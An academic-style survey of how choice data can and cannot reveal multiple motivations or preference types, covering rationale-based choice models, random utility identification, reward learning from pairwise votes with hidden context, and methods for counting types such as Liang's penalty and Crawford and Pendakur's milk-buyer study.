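Ambrus and Rozen's theorem covers rules that combine the selves' utility functions in a way that depends on the menu. The six selves in the previous section's table follow such a rule. They choose chicken over steak, chicken over frog's legs, and steak from the full menu, a combination of choices that no ordered rationales can explain.

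Under ordered elimination, a group of selves cannot cancel out on most menus and decide the choice on one. When only two options are available, the first rationale that ranks them determines the choice, and no later rationale can reverse it. So if earlier rationales have not ranked a pair, a new rationale must either rank it the way the person chooses or leave it unranked.

### What choices reveal about the two steps

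Even when two ordered rationales explain someone's choices, other pairs often explain them equally well. Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, worked out what all such pairs have in common.

They give a test for each step. Suppose a person chooses b from a menu, but chooses neither a nor b once a is added. Then a must rank above b in the first rationale, because adding a eliminated b in the first step. Now suppose the person chooses a from a menu containing b, but chooses b when further options are added. Then a ranks above b in the second rationale. It can't do so in the first, because then b could never be chosen while a was available.

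We can apply both tests to the driver, who takes C when only A and C are open but takes A when B is open too. So B ranks above C in the first rationale, and C ranks above A in the second. The choices don't reveal which rationale puts A above B. The driver may find A quieter than B or only shorter, as Manzini and Mariotti point out in their 2005 draft. The choices also don't reveal how the driver compares the lengths of B and C, because C is eliminated in the first step whenever B is available.

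Knowing what a rationale stands for can help. If A were quieter than B, and B quieter than C, then A would be quieter than C, and the driver would never take C over A. An observer who knows that the first rationale is traffic can therefore conclude that the driver prefers A to B because of A's length. Dutta and Horan's general result does not make this assumption, and their rationales need not be transitive.

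People who never violate IIA reveal the least about the two steps, because their single ranking can be divided between the two rationales in any way, or assigned entirely to one, without changing their choices. Dutta and Horan show that, apart from comparisons in the second rationale that never affect a choice, the division is unique only if the two tests together account for every choice from a pair.

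### Justifying an earlier choice

A different rule allows much stronger identification. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model people who adjust their goals to justify what they have already done. A person makes a first choice, learns something new and then makes a second choice. At the second choice, they also adopt a rationale v, which here means a utility function that makes sense of their past. They choose the action and the rationale together to maximize

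(1 − γ)·u + γ·(v − v*)

Here u is material utility, the person's actual stake in the outcome. The term v* is the most they could have achieved according to v if they had known everything from the start, so v − v* is zero when v fully justifies what they did. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about justification.

Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and there is a snowstorm on the day. The game is worth $180 to him, but driving through the snow costs him the equivalent of $200, so going would leave him $20 worse off than staying home. If he stays home, he has wasted $100 and no opinion about basketball can justify the purchase, so his total is −100. If he goes, his material utility is −120, but he can justify buying the ticket by convincing himself that the game is worth at least $300. His total is then −120(1 − γ), so he goes if γ is more than one sixth.

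The rule restricts behaviour in ways that a general taste for honouring sunk costs would not. If Bob's ticket was free and he lost $100 to an unexpected bill, he stays at home, because he made no choice that needs justifying. If he bought a financial option and exercising it would lose him another $20, he lets it expire, because he can't convince himself that less money is better.

Eyster and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich record of second choices identifies γ exactly. It also identifies material utility and the non-redundant rationales, up to multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. A rationale is redundant if the person could also adopt a scaled-down version of it, which would never make the past look worse. By convention, material utility is not redundant.

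Identification here doesn't require a small number of rationales. The theorem assumes that the person can adopt any average of two available rationales, so there are infinitely many. The theory has to restrict their content instead. If Bob could adopt a rationale that is indifferent between all outcomes, it would justify anything he had done, and he would maximize material utility. For applications, Eyster and colleagues recommend allowing only rationales that some people would follow if they had full information. This allows a rationale for paying $100 and driving through snow to see a game, because some fans would knowingly do that, but excludes one for paying $100 to eat the ticket, because virtually nobody would.

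The theorem requires a lot of data, because the observer must see how the person chooses among lotteries from many menus after giving up different alternatives at the first choice. Choices made when the person gave up nothing reveal material utility. The observer then finds a lottery that the person values as highly as a regretted one but could fully justify, and its material utility measures the effect of the regret. Some of these observations follow first choices that the person would never make deliberately, which Eyster and colleagues treat as slips of the hand. They call the procedure abstract and expect researchers to use simpler ones in practice.

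### Rejecting only the worst options

*Choice by Rejection* (Bhardwaj and Manocha, 2021) changes one detail of shortlisting. The person first rejects only the options that the first rationale ranks below some option on the menu and above none, then uses the second rationale to choose the best of the rest. The first rationale must be transitive but may leave pairs unranked, and the second ranks every pair.

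This small change can explain the diner who orders chicken over frog's legs. Suppose he also orders steak over frog's legs. His first rationale ranks chicken first, steak second and frog's legs last, and his second ranks steak above chicken. When only steak and chicken are available, he rejects steak because it ranks lowest on the first rationale. When frog's legs are also available, he rejects them instead, then chooses steak over chicken using the second rationale. Two rationales applied in a fixed order therefore explain his choices, which no number of rationales could explain under Manzini and Mariotti's form of elimination.

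The rule also allows a person to switch from one option to another and back as more become available. Bhardwaj and Manocha describe a hiring committee that first compares publications. Applicant z has the best record, x a weaker one and w the weakest, while y works in a field that the committee can't compare with theirs. The committee's overall ranking, from best to worst, is x, y, z, w. It hires x when only x and y apply. When z also applies, it rejects x for weaker publications and hires y. When w applies as well, it rejects w instead and hires x.

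Choice by rejection remains falsifiable. Someone who follows it never chooses an option that loses to every other option on the menu in pairwise choices, and never switches between the same two options a third time as the menu grows. The rule also lets us infer more about the diner than we could from his orders alone. His first rationale must be the one just described, and his second must rank steak above chicken. We can't tell where frog's legs rank in the second, because he rejects them whenever anything else is available.

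### Whether choices can single out the rule

These conclusions depend on the assumed rule, and we may not be able to tell from choices which rule a person follows. Manzini and Mariotti prove that on any finite collection of finite menus, lexicographic semiorders can explain exactly the same choices as ordered rationales that contain no cycles. This holds even if each criterion in the semiorder only sorts options into good, neutral and bad. The two models are no longer equivalent when there are infinitely many menus, but nobody will ever have a record of that many choices. We therefore can't tell from a finite record whether someone ignores small differences or uses rationales without any thresholds.

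Another danger is that theorists will choose the rule to fit the data. Sean Horan notes that models of this kind have proliferated since 2007. A theorist who switches from shortlisting to choice by rejection because shortlisting can't explain the diner's choices gains some of the freedom that a limit on the number of motivations was supposed to remove.

Defenders of structured models can reply that many rival rules do make different predictions. The table compares several of them. In one, by Borah and Garg and discussed by Bhardwaj and Manocha, a person drops the worst option according to one complete ranking and then picks the best remaining option according to another.

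| Rule | Choices from pairs run in a circle | Winner of every pair loses on the whole menu | Switch between two options and back as the menu grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Two ordered rationales | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Any number of ordered rationales | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Drop the single worst, then pick the best | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
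| Choice by rejection | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any number of rankings in no fixed order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A researcher with a few choices from small menus could rule out several rows. The diner's orders, for example, leave only the last three. This reply works against the charge that the choice of rule is arbitrary, provided that the researcher specifies the candidate rules in advance and tests whichever one remains on new choices. But choices can't distinguish between rules that allow the same behaviour, such as the two that Manzini and Mariotti proved equivalent.

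Knowing the right rule and the right rationales may still not be enough to identify a person's values. Dutta and Horan describe two people who both choose by shortlisting. The first person's initial rationale is a genuine but incomplete preference, and the second rationale only breaks ties. The other person's initial rationale reflects only which products catch their attention, and the second is their genuine preference. An adviser who wanted to give each of them what they prefer would need to know which step expresses that preference, but could not learn this from their choices if both people chose the same things.

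## The view that richer data can take the place of assumptions

Dutta and Horan's adviser could ask the two shortlisters what they want. Many researchers who train language models take much the same approach to ambiguous choices. They blame limited data, usually one anonymous vote between two answers, and argue that better questions would remove the need for many of theorists' assumptions. Developers could ask for the best of three answers, ask the same person twice, or let people decline to choose. Economists have made similar proposals involving lotteries and surveys.

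### Three populations with the same pairwise votes

Suppose a company asks its users to compare three answers, A, B and C, two at a time. If half the users rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50. The same happens if the users are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, or if nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random each time. The company might build two versions of its product in the first case, more in the second and only one in the third, but it can't tell which case it is in by collecting more of these votes, because they would only confirm the 50/50 split.

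| What the company asks | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | All six rankings equally common | Everyone picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, once per person | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Best of three, once per person | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | 33% each | 33% each |
| A full ranking, once per person | Two rankings, 50% each | Six rankings, 17% each | Six rankings, 17% each |
| B or C, put to those who chose A over B | 100% choose B | 33% choose B | 50% choose B |
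| A full ranking, twice per person | Everyone repeats their ranking | Everyone repeats their ranking | 17% repeat their ranking |

A three-way choice reveals the first population, where nobody ranks B first, but it can't separate the other two. One full ranking from each person can't separate them either, because people who rank at random also produce all six rankings equally often. The company has to ask the same people to rank the options again. Those with a settled ranking will repeat it, while those who rank at random will repeat theirs only one time in six.

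The company could also keep using pairs if it recorded which votes came from the same person. In the first population, everyone who chose A over B will also choose B over C. In the second, only a third of the people who chose A over B will, because three of the six rankings put A above B and only one of those three puts B above C.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind. It shows that no estimator in a broad class, which includes most practical learning methods, can reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons how much people differ in the value they put on one answer over another, even with unlimited data. Reliable estimation becomes possible with two comparisons from each person.

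### Why choices from every menu are not enough

Economists often assume they have much richer data than pairwise votes, namely the share of people who choose each option from every possible menu. With three options, these data determine the share of people who hold each ranking, if we treat someone who picks at random as drawing a new ranking every time. Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that with four options, the data usually don't determine those shares.

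*Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) retells Fishburn's example with an apple (1), a banana (2), cherries (3) and a dragonfruit (4). In one population, half the people rank the fruits 1234, from best to worst, and half rank them 2143. In another, half rank them 1243 and half 2134. Everyone in both populations prefers 1 and 2 to 3 and 4. If a menu offers both 1 and 2, each gets half the choices, and if it offers only one of them, everyone chooses it. If it offers only 3 and 4, each gets half. The two populations therefore produce the same choice shares on every menu, although they share no ranking.

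The choice shares show how many people prefer apples to bananas and how many prefer cherries to dragonfruit, but not whether these are the same people. If a customer has just picked an apple over a banana, a shop deciding whether to recommend cherries or dragonfruit next should recommend cherries in the first population and dragonfruit in the second.

Fishburn's example is one of many. In *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, Turansick (2021) proves that choice shares cannot identify a population that contains two rankings with the same top group and the same bottom group of options but a different order within each group. With four or more options, any population that contains every ranking contains such a pair. An analyst can restore identification by ruling out some rankings in advance, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that the share of rankings the analyst can keep falls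 rapidly towards zero as options are added.

Following the same people from menu to menu would solve the problem. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) notes that the distribution of preferences can always be recovered if the observer sees joint choices across any number of menus, but says it is far-fetched to expect such data.

Another solution is to offer people lotteries. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, and we set everyone's utility at 0 for $0 and 1 for $100. Under expected utility theory, someone prefers a sure $50 to a chance q of $100 (and otherwise $0) if their utility for $50 is more than q. If 70% take the sure $50 when q is 0.5 and 40% still take it when q is 0.6, then 30% have a utility for $50 between 0.5 and 0.6. By varying q, we can trace the whole distribution of utilities for $50.

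With more prizes, each person has several unknown utilities, and we need to know how these utilities vary together across the population, which the fruit data didn't show. Choices among lotteries that mix the prizes provide this information, because they show how every weighted sum of the utilities is distributed. By a standard theorem in probability, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities. Gul and Pesendorfer first proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries identify the distribution of preferences if everyone follows expected utility theory.

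Many people don't maximize expected utility, as the Allais paradox shows. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, asks whether lottery choices still identify a unique distribution of preferences when people depart from it. The distribution is still unique if people may also be averse to disappointment, but not for a broader class of preferences that includes these. Disappointment aversion adds one number per person for how differently they weigh prizes above and below the lottery's overall value. For another class, in which each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. So whether lottery data are rich enough depends on which theory of risk the observer assumes.

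### What a reward model learns from mixed motives

Developers of language models have mostly pooled pairwise votes and fitted a single reward function to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this procedure computes when people vote for different reasons. They call anything that affects the votes but is missing from the training data "hidden context", such as the voter's identity, the voter's goal or a passing error of judgement.

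If the data cover all pairs equally, the learned reward provably ranks the answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others. For example, suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against each of the other answers, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The learned reward therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first.

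The votes also don't measure how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions them and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants is worth 1.2 units to the average student, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. If the minority gained only 2 units, the average student would lose 0.4, and the vote would be the same. No method that uses only the votes could get the average right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that comparisons with hidden context may not even reveal which option has the higher average value.

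In that proof, each person always votes for the option they like better in the context. If people are noisily rational, those who care more vote more consistently, so the votes contain some information about strength of preference. But fitting one reward function uses that information poorly. *The Sign Estimator* finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang question whether standard methods satisfy users even on average.

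Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their account on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which half the votes were for the more helpful answer and half for the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness votes and 25.1% for the combined model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, which it did 49.5% of the time.

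They also trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of just one. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the two combined, a sign that something unseen was affecting the votes. Another version preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the jailbreaks when they compared average scores. When they compared scores near the bottom of each range, this fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

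This method uses the same pairwise votes, so it can't overcome their limits. It gets a range of scores from them by assuming something about the range, for instance that it follows a bell curve. If half the users rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, equal average scores with ranges of any width fit the votes perfectly. A wide range is a good reason to look more closely at an answer, but it doesn't show who wants what.

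### Asking for the best of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose changing the question. In their model, each person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance, detail and style. People differ in their weights, and each person is noisily rational. Single pairwise votes fail here too, because the votes of two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite weights cancel out.

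Suppose half the users like long answers and half dislike them just as strongly. We code the lengths of a short, a medium and a long answer as −2, 0 and 2, and give the two groups of users weights of 1 and −1. When people choose between two answers, every pair splits 50/50, as it would if nobody cared about length. But when they pick the best of all three, the long and short answers get 44% each and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get 33%.

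People who hold this view draw on a theorem that Fox and three colleagues proved in 2012. It shows that if an unlimited number of people each make one choice among three or more options, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires the features to vary freely in every direction, including among answers that are almost alike. Very large weights must be rare enough, as they are in most familiar distributions. The answers people see must also not depend on their tastes. A company can meet this last condition by assigning prompts at random, but the condition is likely to fail if users write their own prompts, because people who like code will ask about code more often.

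In the table above, choices of the best of three could not distinguish a population spread over all six rankings from one that picks at random. The theorem is consistent with that result, and it allows more to be learned from choices because it assumes more. If people have no preferences, their choices stay random however much the answers change, but if they have different tastes, the share choosing each answer shifts as the answers become longer or more detailed. The observer can interpret those shifts only by assuming that tastes are weighted sums of known features and that the noise has a known form.

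Pairs can also work if each person votes on many of them. We can then solve for a person's weights from

w·(ψ(A) − ψ(B)) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here w is the list of weights, ψ(A) and ψ(B) are the features of the two answers, and p is the probability that the person picks A. Each pair gives one equation, so we need at least as many different pairs as there are features. We also need to know p for each pair, which a single vote doesn't reveal. Chidambaram and colleagues expect realistic reward models to have so many features that this would take an impractical number of votes.

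They tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities. The first two were exact opposites, each with 30% of the users, and the third had the other 40%. Each user made one choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy", and a program sorted the users into types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best model predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly when trained on pairs, and 58.4% for both when trained on three-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%.

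Three-way choices therefore helped where the theory predicted, but only slightly. By comparison, models trained on plentiful data with the personalities already known reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite pair. Some of the gain may have come from the extra information in a choice among three phrases rather than two. The simulated users also chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so the experiment could not test what happens when people choose differently.

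### What a split vote can mean

When users split over an answer, what a developer should do depends on the reason for the split. If it is noise, the developer should average it out. If it reflects lasting differences, different users should perhaps get different answers. If users have no preference, it may be better to ask them something else. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a developer can't determine which of these explanations is true from anonymous votes between two answers.

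Suppose 70% vote for A and 30% for B. Everyone may lean towards A and vote for it 70% of the time, or 70% may always vote for A and 30% always for B. Or 60% may have no preference and split evenly because the form makes them choose, while the other 40% all prefer A. We can learn only the average lean towards A from the votes.

Asking the same people again separates lasting differences from noise. Two people drawn at random from this population disagree 42% of the time. The lasting part of that disagreement is exactly 42% minus the rate at which people contradict their own earlier vote. It is zero if people contradict themselves 42% of the time, and the full 42% if they never do. A developer who also wants to know how many people have no preference needs to give them an option to abstain as well as asking them again.

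Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on synthetic data that met their assumptions, which real people may violate. One assumption is that a person's repeated answers are independent once the person's stable tendencies are accounted for. Someone who remembers their first answer and wants to seem consistent will repeat it, which makes noise look like a lasting difference. Someone who has no preference but always clicks the left-hand answer will also appear to have a stable preference if the order of the answers stays the same. Some people may also abstain because they are tired.

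### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in a 1964 study that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers to several questions were close to random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the feedback used to train language models may have the same problem, especially on questions about values. They call such answers non-attitudes.

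They distinguish these from preferences that people construct on the spot, which depend on the wording. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, though the facts are the same. In other cases, the question is ambiguous. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, so they disagree about the word rather than the answer.

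Meaningless answers don't necessarily cancel out in a large sample, and they didn't in two datasets of human feedback that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

These figures show that inconsistent annotators lean in a particular direction, but not that the remaining annotators are right. Someone with several motivations may also answer inconsistently, because they think of safety on one day and usefulness on another. A filter for inconsistency would remove this person along with people who have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept this point, since they think it can be reasonable to treat someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. Their main test for non-attitudes is whether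 the question gives people anything to have a preference about. For example, an annotator who rates a routine greeting very differently each time is probably not torn between values.

Consistency checks also miss anyone who misreads the question the same way every time. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all. To find such people, researchers have to compare how different groups respond to related questions, or ask annotators what they thought the word meant.

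### Recovering types from totals

Sometimes an observer can't go back to the same people and has only totals, such as a café's sales. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask what such totals reveal if the observer knows which options each type of person might choose. They write the model as

p = Mπ

where p lists the share of choices each option receives, π lists the share of people of each type, and M gives the probability that each type chooses each option. The observer knows which entries of M are zero but not the size of the others.

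Suppose the café sells salad, omelettes and steak. Vegans choose only the salad, vegetarians choose the salad or the omelette, and other customers may choose anything. We can match each type to a different dish it might choose, with vegans matched to salad, vegetarians to omelettes and the rest to steak. Kops and colleagues prove that identification is possible exactly when such a matching exists. If there is only one matching, as there is here, two different mixes of customers can never produce the same sales while each type's choice probabilities stay the same. If there are several matchings, two mixes can produce the same sales only through an exact coincidence in the probabilities. If there is no matching, different mixes can always produce the same sales. For instance, if some customers eat only raw food and also have to choose the salad, we can't tell from sales how many of the salad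 eaters are vegans.

This identification is weaker than it may appear, because the café has to know each group's choice probabilities to calculate the mix of customers. Suppose it sells 50% salads, 30% omelettes and 20% steaks, and vegetarians choose equally between salad and omelette. If the customers who eat steak always order it, they make up 20% of the total and vegetarians 60%. If they order steak half the time and each of the other dishes a quarter of the time, they and the vegetarians each make up 40%. In both cases the remaining 20% of customers order only salad, and the sales from this one menu are the same. Kops and colleagues show that observing choices on several occasions can identify the probabilities as well as the mix, under further conditions.

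Kops and colleagues note that the types may be different people or states that one person passes through, so the theorem also applies to a diner with several motivations. But the observer has to know beforehand what each motivation could never lead the diner to choose. We know this about vegans by definition, but it is much less obvious for thrift or indulgence.

### Using what people say alongside what they do

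Surveys can ask about situations people haven't faced, but people often don't do what they say they will. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use such answers without assuming they are accurate. In their example, one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever the terms, and another reports 90% if the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but their answers still show that they are different kinds of people.

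This helps with a common problem. Suppose we want to know how much poor health makes older people stop working. People in poor health may also be less keen on their jobs, so a simple comparison would mix the two causes. Imagine that half the people in a survey say they would keep working whatever their health, and half say they would stop if it got worse. In the first group, 90% work when healthy and 80% when ill. In the second, 60% work when healthy and 40% when ill. Healthy and ill people are equal in number, but the first group makes up 70% of the healthy and only 30% of the ill.

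In this case, 81% of healthy people work and 52% of ill people do, a gap of 29 points. If we instead compare healthy and ill people who gave the same survey answers, then average over the two answer groups, the gap is 15 points. This smaller gap is the effect of health. We used people's predictions only to group similar people, so the predictions didn't have to be accurate.

Méango and colleagues applied their method to the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey. In 2016, some respondents under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and the 2018 survey recorded what happened. Their predictions implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual behaviour implied a smaller effect, and estimates combining the two were close to those from behaviour alone. If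 the method's assumptions hold, inaccurate predictions were a bigger problem here than hidden differences between healthy and ill people. When the predictions and behaviour come from separate samples, the method gives only a range for the effect.

The main assumption is that the survey answers capture all the hidden traits that affect both people's health and their decision to work. If some people in poor health have less supportive employers and the answers don't reflect this, the estimate will be wrong. Even a correct estimate doesn't show whether the people who stop working when ill wanted to stop.

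### What more answers leave open

Suppose the college chatbot's developer could ask every student anything, as often as necessary. Repeated rankings would show which students want to read about grants, and lotteries would show how much each student values grant information relative to the best and worst answers the chatbot could give. But the lottery method sets the worst answer at 0 and the best at 1 for every student, so it can't show whether the difference between 0 and 1 means more to a student who can't otherwise afford college than to one who can. The developer needs that comparison to decide whether the minority's gain outweighs the majority's annoyance, and has to get it from something other than the students' choices.

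Richer data also don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that an answer is another action, and needs a planner to connect it to values. Annotators who reliably prefer longer responses may value detail, or they may mistake length for quality. Either way, they would give the same rankings when asked again, choose the longest of three responses, and see no reason to abstain.

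## Can the number of motivations be learned from the data?

A theorist can try to estimate the number of motivations from the choices themselves. One estimate, from Kalai and colleagues, is the smallest number of rankings that can explain all the choices, but it doesn't allow for mistakes. If a diner with a single ranking misreads the menu once, that one order can require a second ranking. A useful estimate has to allow for such mistakes, so the analyst has to decide how many odd choices are enough to count as evidence of another motivation.

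### Charging a price for each ranking

Liang makes that decision explicit. For each number k, let ε_k be the number of choices that even the best set of k rankings leaves unexplained. Her method picks the k that minimizes

k + λ·ε_k

The analyst adds a ranking only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as mistakes. If λ is greater than 1, a single odd choice is enough to justify adding a ranking, and the method returns Kalai and colleagues' number. If λ is very small, the method returns one ranking and treats every choice that doesn't fit it as an error, as Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985.

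She illustrates the method with a version of Luce and Raiffa's restaurant that has ten main dishes, ranked from easiest to hardest to cook. Half the possible menus also list frog's legs. Customers take frog's legs as a sign of a good chef, so they prefer harder dishes when frog's legs are on the menu and easier ones otherwise. They are noisily rational, so on a menu of three dishes they take their second choice about 12% of the time and their third about 2%. Nobody orders the frog's legs. The analyst sees only menus and orders, and doesn't know there are two preferences.

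| Number of rankings | Expected unexplained orders per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 534 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | Fewer than 1 |

The second ranking explains 464 more orders, while the third and fourth explain about 32 each. With any penalty between 33 and 464 orders per ranking, the method therefore reports two preferences. An analyst who insisted on explaining every order would report six, four of which would describe only slips.

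The 69 orders left over are an undercount of customers' mistakes. If someone means to order the harder of two dishes but orders the easier one, the other ranking explains the order, so the mistake isn't counted. On a menu of two dishes, two opposite rankings can explain any order.

### When the estimate is right

Liang proves that the method finds the true number under certain conditions. Suppose people have K rankings and follow one of them each time, but make mistakes with probability at most p. The rankings must also produce enough choices that need different rankings to explain them. To measure this, imagine the choices without any mistakes, and sort as many as possible into non-overlapping groups of K. Within each group, the K choices must all differ, and all K chosen options must have been available every time, so no ranking can explain more than one of the choices. Let d be the long-run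 ratio of groups to choices.

If the price of a ranking is a fraction q of all the choices, and

p ≤ q ≤ d(1 − p)^K

then the probability that the method returns exactly K approaches 1 as the data grow. The lower limit ensures that there aren't enough mistakes to pay for an extra ranking. The upper limit ensures that every true ranking pays for itself. A group survives without any mistakes with probability at least (1 − p)^K, and an analyst who leaves out one ranking fails to explain at least one choice in each surviving group.

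For example, suppose people have two exactly opposite rankings and follow each half the time. Then d is ½. If they make mistakes on 10% of their choices, any penalty per ranking between 10% and about 40% of the data works. This range narrows as K grows, because d can't exceed 1/K. Liang calculates that this method can recover five rankings only if people err on no more than about 10% of choices, and ten only if they err on no more than about 5%.

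No amount of data helps if d is zero, which can happen in several ways. A person may have a motivation that never affects their choices while the observer is watching. Two rankings may agree on every menu the observer sees. Or one ranking may be redundant. If someone's three rankings of A, B and C are ABC, ACB and CBA, every choice the second explains is also explained by the first or the last. In each case the method misses a motivation, because it counts only those needed to explain the observed choices.

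The theorem also assumes that every deliberate choice is the best option according to one of the rankings. Sen's tea-party guest, who always takes the second-largest slice, violates this assumption. With eight slices and no mistakes, an analyst who added rankings until they explained every odd choice would settle on three, even though the guest has only one. More observations of the guest would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number.

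Finding the right number of motivations usually isn't enough to identify the rankings. For most sets of two rankings, and all sets of three or more, a different set explains at least as much. The restaurant's customers are a rare exception because their two rankings of the ten dishes are exact opposites. Liang offers two ways to learn more in other cases.

The first is to penalize each combination of menu and choice that the rankings allow, instead of each ranking. With enough data, this recovers the set of choices that people make deliberately, even though several sets of rankings might produce it. However, this is guaranteed only if every deliberate combination occurs more often than all the mistakes put together. The restaurant has 2,026 equally common menus, so its customers would have to err less than once in 2,000 orders, but they err more than once in ten.

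The second way is to record the context of each choice, because context shows which choices belong together. Suppose the data show every customer's age and sex, but only age affects what people want. The analyst looks for the assignment of rankings to groups that uses the fewest different rankings and leaves the fewest mistakes. With enough data, this reveals that there are two rankings and what they are.

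### A price is not a limit

Liang's method replaces a guess about the number of motivations with a guess about mistakes. The right penalty for adding a motivation depends on p and d, which the analyst doesn't know. Her rule of thumb is to set the penalty slightly above the share of choices that the analyst believes are mistakes. She also suggests checking how much the penalty can change without changing the answer, since a number that holds only for a narrow range of penalties requires very specific values of p and d.

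Three orders that conflict in the way described above would refute the claim that a diner has at most two rankings and never errs. No record of choices could refute a penalty for each additional ranking, because the penalty yields a number of rankings for any record, and the remaining choices count as mistakes. To get a refutable hypothesis from the penalty, the analyst has to add a claim about how common mistakes are.

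A penalty for each additional ranking still implies a limit. If each additional ranking has to explain at least 5% of the choices, there can never be more than 20 rankings. The data determine the actual number within that limit. This is an advantage over a fixed limit when nobody has a good reason for choosing two over three.

### How many kinds of milk buyer?

In *How many types are there?*, Crawford and Pendakur (2013) counted types in a population of shoppers. Their main sample covers 500 Danish households' purchases of six kinds of milk over a month and the prices they paid. Prices make it possible to compare households that never faced the same menu. Suppose one household buys mostly skimmed milk and another mostly whole milk, and each could have bought the other's basket for less than it spent. Each has shown that it prefers its own basket, so they can't share a utility function.

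No single utility function could explain more than two-thirds of the households, but five types were enough to explain all of them. Crawford and Pendakur call this remarkably few for 500 observations. Liang applied her method to their figures, which imply the following counts.

| Number of types | Households unexplained | Further households explained by the last type added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | – |
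| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

If about 5% of purchases are mistakes, the penalty for each type is 25 households, and the method reports three types. Defending five types requires assuming that at most 1.6% of purchases are mistakes. Liang concludes that the last two types are better understood as error.

That seems likely, but the table has no sharp break like the one in the restaurant example. An analyst who thought 12% of purchases were mistakes would set the penalty for each type at 60 households and report two types. And the eight households behind the fifth type might be a minority with its own tastes, such as people who buy only organic milk. The method can't distinguish such a group from a few careless shoppers because it uses only size to separate them.

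Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, showed that finding the smallest number of types is the same as the graph colouring problem in mathematics. Each person is a dot, and a line joins any two people whose choices contradict each other. The problem is to colour the dots with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Each colour is a type, and the smallest possible number of colours is called the chromatic number of the graph.

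The number of types needed can be larger than the largest group of people who all contradict one another. Suppose five shoppers sit in a ring and each contradicts only the two neighbours. No three of them all contradict one another, but they need three types, because alternating two types around a ring of five leaves two neighbours with the same one. Often people can be divided into the same number of types in several ways, so the number doesn't determine who belongs with whom. Cosaert uses cluster analysis, which groups similar people, to make the assignment, and applies it to data on how much Dutch people work.

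Checking choices only in pairs misses some conflicts. Three shoppers' choices can contradict one another in a circle, like the drinks in the earlier example, even when a single ranking can explain any two of them. Liang's proof therefore uses a more general graph, in which one edge can join three or more choices that no single ranking explains.

Recent work suggests that conflicts of this larger kind are common. In *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, Seror (2026) studied the grocery purchases of 480 American households over 26 months. The method repeatedly draws a sample of each household's purchases, sorts the households into groups that could share a utility function, and records how often each pair lands in the same group. Two households considered alone were compatible 99% of the time, but this fell to 37% when they also had to be compatible with everyone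 else in their group.

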